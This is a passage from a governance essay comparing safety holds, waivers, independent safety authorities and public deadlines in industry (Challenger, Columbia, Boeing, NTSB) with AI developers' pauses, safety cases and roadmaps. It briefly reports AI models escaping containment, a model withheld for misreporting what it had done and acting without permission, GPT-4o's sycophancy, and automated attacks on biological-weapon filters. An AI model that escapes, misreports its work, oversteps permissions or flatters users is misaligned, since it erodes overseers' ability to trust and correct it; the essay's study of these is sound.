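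These tests are good evidence that a pause can get work done quickly, since the company found and repaired several escape routes in a week and a half. They also suggest that the August pause worked less well, because OpenAI had spent weeks hardening its research systems before it resumed training, and a model still got out a month later. A pause's usefulness depends on the test that ends it, and in all three pauses the company both set the test and judged the result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a separate review and had not verified its repairs.

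### From pauses to permanent conditions

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would be a standing requirement, unlike an emergency pause, which ends when the emergency seems to be over. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Nuclear operators already prepare safety cases, but OpenAI concedes that AI developers cannot yet make theirs as rigorous.

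According to the Chinese report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the proposal would have several senior managers review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. That pause addresses the weakness at Texas City, where the start-up review depended on somebody remembering it.

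The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and from staff use to public release.

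OpenAI had also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company did so because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so much of the work behind the lost release can still be used.

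Anthropic announced its own hold on 30 November, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, until it had improved its security and alignment work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that it also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research into making later models more capable. Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reports that the delay could run past January if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay, so its staff had more chance to plan the work than OpenAI's had in September.

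### The launch constraint on Challenger

The £1.4 million cost of stopping the line would persuade a plant manager to pay for faster delivery of a valve, but it also gives the manager a reason to run the line without the valve. Critics of holds expect this to happen often. Managers are most likely to waive a hold when routine work is urgent, because that is when the hold costs most.

The best-documented example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission led by William Rogers found that hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters. Each joint relied on a pair of rubber O-rings to contain the gas.

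On a shuttle flight in April 1985, gas burned through the first of two O-rings in a joint near a booster's nozzle and damaged the second. That July, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, placed a launch constraint on every later flight. The Rogers Commission described the constraint as a response to a safety problem serious enough to justify not launching. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. A different joint, between two booster segments, failed on Challenger, but it also depended on two O-rings and had a history of similar damage.

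Mulloy gave the Commission a milder definition. He thought the constraint required the project to consider whether the previous flight had revealed anything that changed the reasons for flying, and to address that at the next readiness review. Under that definition, a safe return was a reason to waive the constraint again, even though the joints had not changed.

Jesse Moore, who ran the shuttle programme from NASA headquarters, and Arnold Aldrich, its manager in Houston, had no chance to object because they did not know about the constraint or the six waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness.

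The constraint also came off the list of open problems. In December 1985 an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, gave 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, including tests the company had not yet done. His manager passed the request to NASA and noted that a full solution would take some time. On 23 January, five days before the launch, Marshall's records showed the problem as closed. Mulloy later told the Commission that this was an error.

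A project manager who refused to waive the constraint in July 1985 might have grounded the fleet for a year or more over a joint that had worked, imperfectly, on every flight so far. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned 15 for 1986. After the accident, it took 32 months to redesign the joint and fly again. The waivers were a grave mistake, but each one must have seemed a small decision compared with grounding the fleet.

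### Two pledges at AI companies

The people who set a hold can also change it or let it lapse. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to reserve 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, for a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. According to a May 2024 Fortune report citing unnamed sources, the team never received that share and managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. No one had settled whether the promise meant 20% every year or a total that could arrive mostly in the fourth year. Jan Leike, who jointly led the team, wrote when he resigned that month that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it.

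If Fortune's account is right, the company could always say that the computing power would come later. If it had reserved a set amount for the team each month and published how much the team had used, the shortfall would have been clear by the autumn of 2023.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment in a new version of the policy. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

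The argument is serious, but a refinery could not use it, because preventing a fire at Richmond is a gain whatever other refineries do. With AI, some of the danger comes from competitors' models, and one company's pause does not reduce that danger. But any developer can use the same argument at any time, since there will nearly always be a less careful rival. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a similar complaint from OpenAI, which says that its pause hurt its competitive position and that it cannot tell whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

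Both companies have since slowed down without a binding promise to do so. Anthropic's six-week delay came nine months after it dropped the pledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but wants progress slow enough to manage safely. He also wants legislation, because one company that ignored voluntary standards could endanger everyone.

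It is uncertain whether voluntary holds will last. In August, Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that this would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify internally (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, an IBTimes UK summary of a later Axios report, says that by November employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their leaders would put profit before safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

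### Making a hold harder to waive

Supporters answer that these failures came from badly written holds. They want each hold to have written exit criteria, and each waiver to have an expiry date and the signature of a named person.

Making waivers expire was not enough at NASA. Each of Mulloy's waivers covered a single flight and lapsed within weeks, but he could simply issue another. NASA also needed to limit how many he could issue, require new evidence for each one and have someone above him sign it. If only Aldrich could have signed a second waiver, and only Moore a third, both men would have known about the O-ring problem by the autumn of 1985. They might still have chosen to fly, but they would have known the risk.

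A written exit criterion would also have made the closure harder to defend. If the constraint had been written to end only when a redesigned joint passed a full-scale firing test, a letter about planned tests could not have closed it. The wording needs to describe the hazard as well as the work. "The model fails to reach the internet in 1,000 attempts" leaves less room for argument than "security review complete", although a company under pressure might still choose an easy test.

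At the tank, suppose the line may not restart after the September shutdown until the new valve has closed in a test with the old sensor disconnected. The supplier sends the wrong valve. A sound waiver might read as follows:

- The line may run until 30 November, when the correct valve is due.
- The maximum fill level stays at its reduced limit, and an operator watches the gauge during every delivery.
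- The plant manager signs by name and tells the operators why.
- After 30 November the line stops. Only the company's head of operations can extend the waiver, once, for no more than 30 days.

The plant loses no production in October, and the manager has a strong reason to keep calling the supplier.

Narrow holds are also easier to keep than broad ones. Anthropic's April freeze covered changes to its environments, and after the July incident OpenAI examined its research workloads one at a time, so each company could restart safe work early. If a plant stopped the line for every faded sign, managers would soon waive holds by habit and operators would hesitate to report faults. Holds therefore suit the few recommendations near the top of a risk ranking, where a manager can explain the stoppage to an idle crew.

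However a hold is worded, the people entitled to rewrite it can weaken or remove it. A written, public rule can at most make the change visible. Journalists reported Anthropic's new policy at once, whereas Moore and Aldrich learned of the launch constraint only after the accident. It also matters who signs the waiver, because a plant manager whose bonus depends on output will sign more readily than someone whose bonus does not.

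## The case for independent authority inside the organisation

A plant manager who puts off installing a second shut-off valve will probably never see a fire as a result. Suppose a plant has five such unfixed hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a fire in any year, and its manager moves on after three years. The chance of a fire during those three years is about 1.5%, so nearly every manager who defers all five fixes will leave with better production figures and no accident. But a company with 40 plants in this condition should expect a fire about once every five years.

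Supporters of independent authority argue that the person responsible for the schedule should not decide whether to decline or delay a safety recommendation. A shutdown hurts even a careful manager's results this month, while the harm from a fire will most likely fall on a successor, the company or the neighbours. Each year without a fire also makes deferring the work seem right. Someone who oversees all 40 plants, and whose pay does not depend on output, has to deal with the fires as well as the savings from deferred work.

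The other remedies inside a company also depend on who makes the decisions. A register records a manager's reasons for declining an item, but the same manager may judge whether those reasons are good enough. A ranking depends on somebody's estimate of the risk, and a hold lasts only until somebody waives it, as the booster project manager did six times before Challenger.

### Four powers

Companies often call a safety team independent without saying what it can do. The team may have any of four powers, which the table illustrates with the example of a safety engineer who wants the second valve.

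| Power | What the safety engineer can do | What the plant manager can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommend the valve | Ignore the advice |
| Be heard | Object before the manager decides, and get a written answer | Disagree and defer the valve |
| Block | Refuse the deferral, so that the line stops on the due date | Fit the valve, or ask someone senior to overrule the engineer |
| Appeal | Take the deferral to the company's board | Keep the line running until the directors decide, unless the rules forbid it |

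Richmond's metallurgists could only advise. A right to be heard would have forced somebody with a budget to answer them, though that person might still have rejected their advice.

Only the power to block settles a dispute the same day, but it is also the most expensive power to misuse. An engineer who wrongly refuses a deferral can cost the plant £40,000 a day and lose nothing personally. An appeal passes the decision to directors, who answer for both production and safety but may not meet for weeks. If the line keeps running until they meet, the plant manager has in effect got the deferral for that time.

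A manager who controls the engineer's pay, staff or access to information can weaken all four powers without formally removing any of them. The Columbia accident investigators found this at NASA.

### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Columbia broke up during its return on 1 February, killing the crew of seven.

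Engineers who studied the launch film could not tell what the foam had done. One tracking site had lost sight of the shuttle, another's footage was out of focus, and a third's showed only the upper side of the wing, according to Spaceflight Now. The engineers had never seen such a large piece of debris strike a shuttle so late in its ascent. Bob Page, who chaired their group, asked the shuttle manager Wayne Hale about photographing the wing in orbit with secret military equipment. Hale had the necessary clearance and pursued the request on the fifth day of the flight, according to NASA (2013).

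A separate group, the Debris Assessment Team, also wanted pictures, but programme managers refused. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the team then had to prove that the wing was dangerously damaged without the images that could have shown it. The board thought managers should instead have had to prove that the shuttle was safe. Without the images, the engineers used a computer model, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects it was designed for. Their findings took 40 minutes to present to one group but were given three minutes at the mission management meeting.

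The schedule was one reason for the refusal. NASA wanted to complete Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this goal had already encouraged managers to keep flying after a foam strike a few months earlier. If they had accepted that foam could endanger a shuttle, they would have had to reconsider the next flights too. During Columbia's mission, the chair of the management team reread the argument for flying after the earlier strike and called it "lousy" in an e-mail.

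But the board also blamed a sincere belief that foam could not seriously harm the shuttle. Taking the decision away from people with a deadline does not correct a mistake that everyone shares. NASA's safety staff attended the relevant meetings and said almost nothing.

The board attributed much of that silence to the way safety work was funded. Shuttle managers bought safety services from NASA's field centres, so they paid the people who checked their work and decided how much checking to buy. One safety official in Houston held several posts and had to independently assess his own activities. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission had recommended a safety office with direct authority, separate from the programmes. NASA created the office but gave it no such authority, and safety staff at the centres still depended on the programmes for funds. Government auditors pointed this out again in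 1990.

The programme also controlled its own waivers. NASA listed 4,222 hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins" (reported by Warwick for FlightGlobal).

The board therefore recommended a technical authority funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would be able to grant waivers. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. With its own budget, the authority might have obtained the pictures of Columbia, or tested how well the wing panels withstood foam, without first persuading the programme that foam was dangerous.

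The board supported the idea by pointing to the US Navy's submarine programmes and to the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks Air Force launches. Launch vehicles under its review had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The two groups may also have differed in their rockets, budgets and payloads, so independent review probably explains only part of the gap. Similarly, strict training and conservative design also contributed to the Navy's record of more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

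NASA accepted the findings and promised to follow the recommendations. In 2005 it gave authority over technical requirements to senior engineers who answered to its chief engineer. It later moved that authority to the field centres, where it remained outside the shuttle programme's chain of command.

The new arrangements were tested in June 2006, when NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, recommended against launching Discovery until NASA had redesigned more of the foam on the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to them but decided to fly, and Discovery returned safely. O'Connor and Scolese had recorded their objections but did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

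O'Connor and Scolese could get their objections heard but could not block the launch. Even so, the person who accepted the risk ran the whole agency and knew exactly who disagreed and why, unlike the senior managers before Challenger. The shuttle's later record is weak evidence of whether the reforms made it safer. It flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about two in three.

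### Boeing's engineers and the FAA

Boeing employs more than 1,000 people who also act for its regulator, the FAA, under an arrangement called an Organization Designation Authorization. They approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft. In this role, they must act independently of Boeing, and they have the formal power to refuse an approval that the company wants.

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of how well such arrangements worked. The panel sat from March 2023 to February 2024 and included specialists from NASA and the FAA. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions. It held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA staff, from line workers to senior executives. The FAA's 2024 *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel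 Review Report* presents the results.

Boeing had reorganised in 2021 to separate the administration of this unit from its design engineers and business units. The panel thought the change left fewer opportunities for interference, but it found several remaining problems:

- Managers could still retaliate through an engineer's salary or place in the ranking for furloughs, which are periods of unpaid leave.
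- Some staff said that after they raised concerns, their leaders treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not requested.
- Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.
- The company supervisor who influenced an engineer's pay and career also took part in the yearly audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.

FAA staff also described cases in which their own managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the company's engineers and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either. An engineer's power to refuse an approval is much weaker if someone can reverse the refusal without hearing the reasons.

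The panel established that pressure and retaliation occurred, but not how common they were. It gave no count of the people affected, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel also asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms had worked, and Boeing supplied none.

The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and committed to tracking each one, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Boeing alone has to carry out 44 of them. One of these is to make the new reporting lines, which Boeing had drawn up three years earlier, work in practice.

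### Who decides at AI developers

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders may approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. In 2024 OpenAI said this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The power to block a release therefore belongs to directors, who are further from the daily work than the advisory group.

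The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the group. That would give the group a veto over people who are also responsible for the release date. A less drastic change would let the leaders impose stricter safeguards than the group recommends but require the board committee's agreement for weaker ones.

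Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees its policy on catastrophic risks. Under the versions of that policy in force before February 2026, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed safety policies from 12 developers and found that only Anthropic described an executive role of this kind in detail.

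Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and whether it should keep developing and deploying them. The report goes to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect directors and will in time be able to appoint a majority of them. This gives the trustees influence over who would hear an appeal, but that influence is not a power to stop a particular release. Employees can report suspected breaches of the company's safety commitments through an anonymous channel.

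Google DeepMind's arrangements are less clear. The February 2025 version of its safety framework named three internal councils that might approve the response to a dangerous capability. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. An engineer there might know where to report a release they thought unsafe, but outsiders cannot tell who could act on the report.

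Stelling and colleagues found that most companies in the industry use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps such as a pause, and do not make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. They scored only what companies had published, so actual practice may be better or worse.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would let any of several senior managers veto a training run. How independent the veto would be depends on who those managers are. If they all have products to release, each has a reason not to be the one who stops the run.

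### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, illustrates the difference between hearing an objection and letting it block a release. The new version, released on 25 April, flattered users excessively, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

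Before OpenAI released the update, the model had done well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured flattery, so the testers had no figure to set against the favourable results. Managers had to weigh a vague doubt against good results, and they released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

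Columbia's engineers had faced a similar difficulty, with far more at stake, when managers wanted evidence that could only have come from pictures that were never taken. In both cases people could voice their doubts, but a concern carried little weight in the process if nobody had measured it.

OpenAI then said that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trials looked good. It also promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch and to add a test for flattery.

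The company's decision in 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over the model's honesty, is consistent with the new rule, as are the safety reviews it had introduced by November. But it has not published who can insist on blocking a release when testers and managers disagree, or how often testers have doubts about models that turn out to be harmless. The second figure would help show how often a tester's veto would block a harmless model.

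### Internal audit

Someone also needs to check whether a company follows its own rules on who decides. Banks and listed companies give much of this work to internal auditors, who examine the organisation's controls and report directly to its board. They do not normally approve or block individual decisions. At a chemical plant, they might take 20 deferrals from the register and check whether the right person signed each one, whether the interim measures existed, and whether anyone overruled the safety engineer without recording a reason.

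Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose the same for AI developers. A chief audit executive would draw up a plan based on the company's main risks, and the board would approve it. The auditors would work at three levels:

| Level | What they would check | How soon the result goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid, and whether filters and refusals work | Quickly, because models and methods of attack change |
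| Surrounding systems | Access controls, monitoring, incident response and protection against theft of the model | More slowly |
| Governance | Release approvals, escalation, overrides and the board's oversight | Slowest, because these rules seldom change |

Governance audits are also the cheapest kind of audit and delay releases the least. At OpenAI, auditors could list every Safety Advisory Group recommendation that leaders had rejected, then check whether the board committee learned of each rejection before or after the release. This would take a few people some weeks, and they would not need expertise in machine learning.

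A yearly audit could easily miss three major model releases, since Gomez and colleagues put the gap between releases at about 110 days. They suggest a mix of regular audits, rapid reviews and continuous checks, with outside specialists to help where the company's staff lack the skills. More frequent audits take more time from the people who build and test the models. Gomez and colleagues also admit that real independence is difficult in a fast-moving, founder-led company.

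Supporters of the proposal cannot yet point to an AI developer where it has prevented a bad release. Few developers had promised to try it when Stelling and colleagues reviewed 12 policies, seven of which scored zero for internal audit. External auditors face less pressure from the company's managers but usually see less of its internal information.

### Knowledge and responsibility

People who run the work often object that independent reviewers soon lose touch with it. An engineer who left the production line five years ago may insist on a precaution that a new design has made unnecessary, or miss a danger it has created. The problem is worse in AI, where a reviewer's experience of a model can be out of date within months.

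The panel found that the Boeing unit acting for the FAA was losing relevant expertise as experienced people left during the pandemic. Engineers outside Washington state reported feeling isolated, with little organised mentoring. The more approvals the remaining experts handled, the less time they had to train others.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Navy's reactor programme regularly moves key headquarters staff into field posts. It also records the reason for every technical requirement, so that newcomers can tell whether it still applies. Its director serves for at least eight years, long enough to see the results of earlier decisions.

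An AI developer could move researchers between model training and safety review in the same way, perhaps for a year at a time. But a reviewer who expects to return to a training team has a reason not to annoy its manager. The company would need to keep that manager out of decisions about the reviewer's pay and next job. It would also need enough permanent reviewers that someone remembers why the company refused something two years earlier.

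The other common objection is that managers will stop feeling responsible for safety. If a safety engineer has to approve every deferral, the plant manager may send up weak requests and let the engineer find the faults. After an accident, the manager can point to the engineer's signature. The engineer may also assume that the manager knows the plant and would not have asked for something dangerous.

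The Navy makes its technical authority responsible for the safety requirements themselves, rather than giving it only a right to inspect other people's work. Programme managers must still meet those requirements within their budgets and cannot relax them alone. Under the same arrangement at the tank, the plant manager would remain accountable for fitting the valve on time. Any request for a deferral would have to give the reasons and the interim measures, and the manager would have to sign it before the safety engineer signed or refused. Both could appeal to the head of operations and then to the board, so the manager would also have a remedy if the engineer were unreasonable.

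This arrangement takes more of senior people's time than letting the plant manager decide, so it suits severe hazards better than minor ones such as faded signs. It also depends on directors being willing to overrule a chief executive. They may hesitate when the company is short of money or a competitor is about to release a product, because they are then also accountable for the schedule.

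## The case for public deadlines and outside checks

Supporters of outside checks want people such as the tank's neighbours and the local fire service to see which safety work is unfinished. An overflow fire would endanger them too, and their pay does not depend on the company's output. The directors who hear an appeal about the valve are responsible for output as well as safety, and everyone below them depends on that output for their pay.

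A plant manager who postpones work on the valve from September to November normally explains the delay only to colleagues, most of whom also want the line to keep running. If the plant had published the date, a neighbour or a local reporter could ask why it had changed, and a second postponement would be harder to explain than the first. Outsiders may also remember the issue for longer. Owners and managers change jobs, but a fire officer who asked about the valve last year can ask the new manager the same question.

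A company can edit its own register, lower a risk score or extend a waiver, and outsiders often learn of it only after an accident. If the company published the deadline and the standard for closing each recommendation, outsiders could notice such changes before an accident. They don't need the power to stop the line to do this, so if they raise a mistaken question, the plant only has to write a reply instead of losing £40,000 a day.

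### Recommendations without the power to compel

The NTSB recommends changes after transport accidents but cannot order anyone to make them. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, it asks recipients to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, with a plan and a timetable. It then asks for an update at every milestone, and at least once a year.

The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* requires the Secretary, whose department includes the FAA, to reply to each recommendation in writing within 90 days. The reply must state whether the department intends to adopt all of the recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse it.

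The NTSB labels each reply and publishes the label in a searchable database, along with the letters from both sides. The main labels are below, with their meanings from the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions*.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open – Acceptable Response | The recipient plans to do what the NTSB asked |
| Open – Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees, or is taking too long |
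| Closed – Acceptable Action | The recipient has done it |
| Closed – Unacceptable Action | The recipient still disagrees, and the NTSB sees no point in arguing further |
| Closed – Reconsidered | The recipient persuaded the NTSB to drop it, for example because the change would not work |

Recipients of a recommendation can therefore win or lose an argument about it in public. If a later investigation finds the same problem, the NTSB repeats the recommendation and notes the repetition in the record.

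The Chemical Safety Board's labels work in much the same way. A recipient who has not replied within 270 days gets an "unacceptable" label, according to the J. J. Keller Compliance Network. The board sometimes applies more pressure, as it did at a public meeting in 2013, where it criticised OSHA's response to its recommendations but also acknowledged the agency's progress and the obstacles it faced, according to The Pump Handle's *Preventable deaths and unacceptable progress* (2013).

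### How many recommendations get done

By August 2026, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) had issued 1,054 recommendations, and 127 of them (12%) were still open, according to a counter on the CSB's *RSS Feeds* page. In January 2017, 24% were open, according to an archived copy of the CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates*. Between those dates, the board issued 266 recommendations and closed 328. However, the 88% now closed include recommendations that recipients refused to carry out.

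The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page separates acceptable closures from unacceptable ones. In 2025 the agency issued 131 recommendations across all forms of transport. It recorded 67 closures as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, so 88% of these were acceptable. A single year's closures can make the system look more effective than it is, because they exclude recommendations that are still open.

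A better method is to check what happened to every recommendation from a given period. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations Through Content and Sentiment*, did this for the 187 aviation recommendations that the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019. All were at least five years old by 31 January 2025.

| Status on 31 January 2025 | Number | Share |
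|---|---|---|
| Closed, and the NTSB was satisfied | 80 | 43% |
| Closed as unacceptable | 29 | 16% |
| Closed for other reasons | 9 | 5% |
| Open, with an acceptable plan | 55 | 29% |
| Open, with an unacceptable response | 14 | 7% |

The median closed recommendation took 1,463 days, or four years, to close. That figure leaves out the 69 recommendations still open, so the usual wait is longer. About two-thirds of the closed recommendations, some 79, closed within 1,766 days, which left more than half of the 187 still open after nearly five years.

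Some recipients acted much faster. In 2018 the NTSB urgently asked the FAA to ban open-door passenger flights that used harnesses passengers could not release quickly, and the FAA banned them three days later. Only two of the 187 recommendations were urgent.

Roggow also used software to score the tone of the letters. Strongly negative words were about twice as common in correspondence about recommendations with unacceptable labels. This fits the idea that recipients who resist are treated more harshly, but it doesn't show that harsh letters change anyone's mind.

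In Europe, national investigators send safety recommendations to EASA, which aims to reply within 90 days. EASA is the first to classify its own response, and it decides when to close each recommendation. According to its *Annual Safety Recommendations Review* (2025), the agency closed 55 recommendations in 2024. It adopted 26 as written, took different corrective action on 18, rejected 9 and judged 2 to be outside its remit. EASA therefore counts 80% as leading to corrective action, up from 68% in 2023.

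The investigators then grade EASA's replies. By the end of the year they had graded 35 of the 55, rating 17 adequate, 8 partially adequate and 10 not adequate. About half were therefore fully adequate, well below 80%. If EASA published only its own assessment, readers would not know about the disagreement.

None of these figures shows that publishing the recommendations caused recipients to act on them. There is no similar set of private recommendations for comparison, and some of the Chemical Safety Board's recommendations have had more than 20 years to close. The aviation figures also mostly concern regulators. The FAA alone received 131 of Roggow's 187 recommendations, while manufacturers received 19 and aircraft operators received 3.

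### Canada's recommendation A16-12

On 31 May 2013 an air ambulance helicopter crashed soon after taking off at night from Moosonee, Ontario, killing two pilots and two paramedics. Transport Canada, the department that regulates aviation, had inspected the operator often but had not got it to correct its faults in time. The inspectors relied on the operator's willingness to fix problems and gave too little weight to its ability to do so.

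The country's accident investigator responded in June 2016 by recommending that Transport Canada require every commercial aviation operator to have a safety management system. Airlines and other operators that accounted for about 95% of passenger miles already had to have one. But about 90% of companies and organisations with aviation certificates, most of them small, were not required to.

Transport Canada agreed in principle and expected to spend a year and a half reviewing its policy. Nearly five years later the review was still under way. The department then split the work into two phases, and its successive replies, collected in the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation A16-12* (2016), gave these dates:

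| Date of reply | Draft rule for phase 1 | Consultation on phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Spring 2025 | After phase 1 |
| September 2024 | Autumn 2026 | Autumn 2024 |
| December 2025 | 2027 | Spring 2026 |

Phase 1 would not have carried out the recommendation even if it had been on time, because it only tidies up the existing rules and extends them to some designers and manufacturers. Small operators come under phase 2, for which Transport Canada is still assessing the risks and has not promised a rule.

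The department blamed the delay on a shortage of resources and on having to respond to an international audit in 2023. Regulators, too, can put off acting on a safety recommendation because of other work. In March 2026 the Transportation Safety Board of Canada accepted that the department had competing priorities, but noted that the first draft rule would appear more than a decade after the recommendation.

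Canada's board has rated every reply since March 2023 "Satisfactory in Part", although the draft rule slipped by about two years in that time, so the rating alone doesn't show the delay. The NTSB's labels are better because it can mark a reply as unacceptable for slowness alone. The Chemical Safety Board's labels can be as uninformative as Canada's. Its current *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* still lists a March 2003 recommendation on fire detection at unstaffed sites as "Open – Acceptable Response".

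The FAA took eight years to meet the NTSB's similar request about charter and commuter operators, and by then the NTSB had repeated it seven times, according to Roggow. The repeated requests may have helped, or the FAA may have had more staff. Both countries published the delay from the start, so publication alone does not explain why only the FAA finished.

### Anthropic's public goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is an AI company's version of a public deadline, with the difference that the company sets its own goals. Anthropic hopes that publishing them will act as a "forcing function", meaning a commitment that pushes departments to coordinate and to give the work priority. It keeps a log of changes, including these from 2026:

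| Date | Goal | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Two experimental security projects | Target moved from 15 May to 30 September |
| 5 May | Better rules on keeping data | Anthropic finished a report but set no further public goal |
| 10 July | Publishing changes to Claude's constitution, which describes how its models should behave | New starting point for the 90-day deadline |
| 19 October | Automated attacks on its own safeguards | Finished before the target of 1 January 2027 |
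| 19 October | Making sure training follows the constitution | Retired |

Moving the date looks like a reasonable decision about priorities. Anthropic announced the change ten days before the deadline, set a new date and explained that it wanted the same people to work on a broader set of security improvements. On 19 October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the two projects. One was a prototype of a research environment under extreme security. Staff had measured how much such an environment would slow their work, but had paid less attention to its physical security "in favor of other work".

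The broader improvements are due on 1 July 2027. The postponement in May will look like good management if Anthropic completes them, but the company's explanation for that delay will look weaker if it postpones them too.

For the goal it finished early, Anthropic compared an automated attacker with people competing for rewards to get past its filters on biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contest took weeks or months. The result is clear, though it covers one kind of filter and Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

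The retired goal is harder to judge. As part of it, Anthropic had started reviewing a representative sample of its training data and rewards to check that they agreed with the constitution. The review found nothing that existing checks had not already caught, so the company stopped doing it routinely. A later repeat also found nothing.

If a second review finds nothing new, the existing checks may have been good enough, or both reviews may have missed the same faults. Anthropic has admitted that its reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about training environments. The company could test for shared misses by planting 20 known faults in a sample. If both reviews caught the same 15, the second would add nothing, but both would have missed the other 5.

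Anthropic also acknowledged that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended, and it promised to publish more about which alignment goals are worth setting. Until it does, the roadmap has no dated alignment goal, although alignment is one of its four main subjects.

Anthropic called the July change a clarification, but it gives the company more time to publish a new constitution. The 90-day deadline used to run from an internal update, and now runs from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. If the company rewrote the constitution on 1 January and deployed such a model on 1 June, the deadline would move from the start of April to the end of August. There may be a good reason for the change, since a draft that never reaches a working model matters less.

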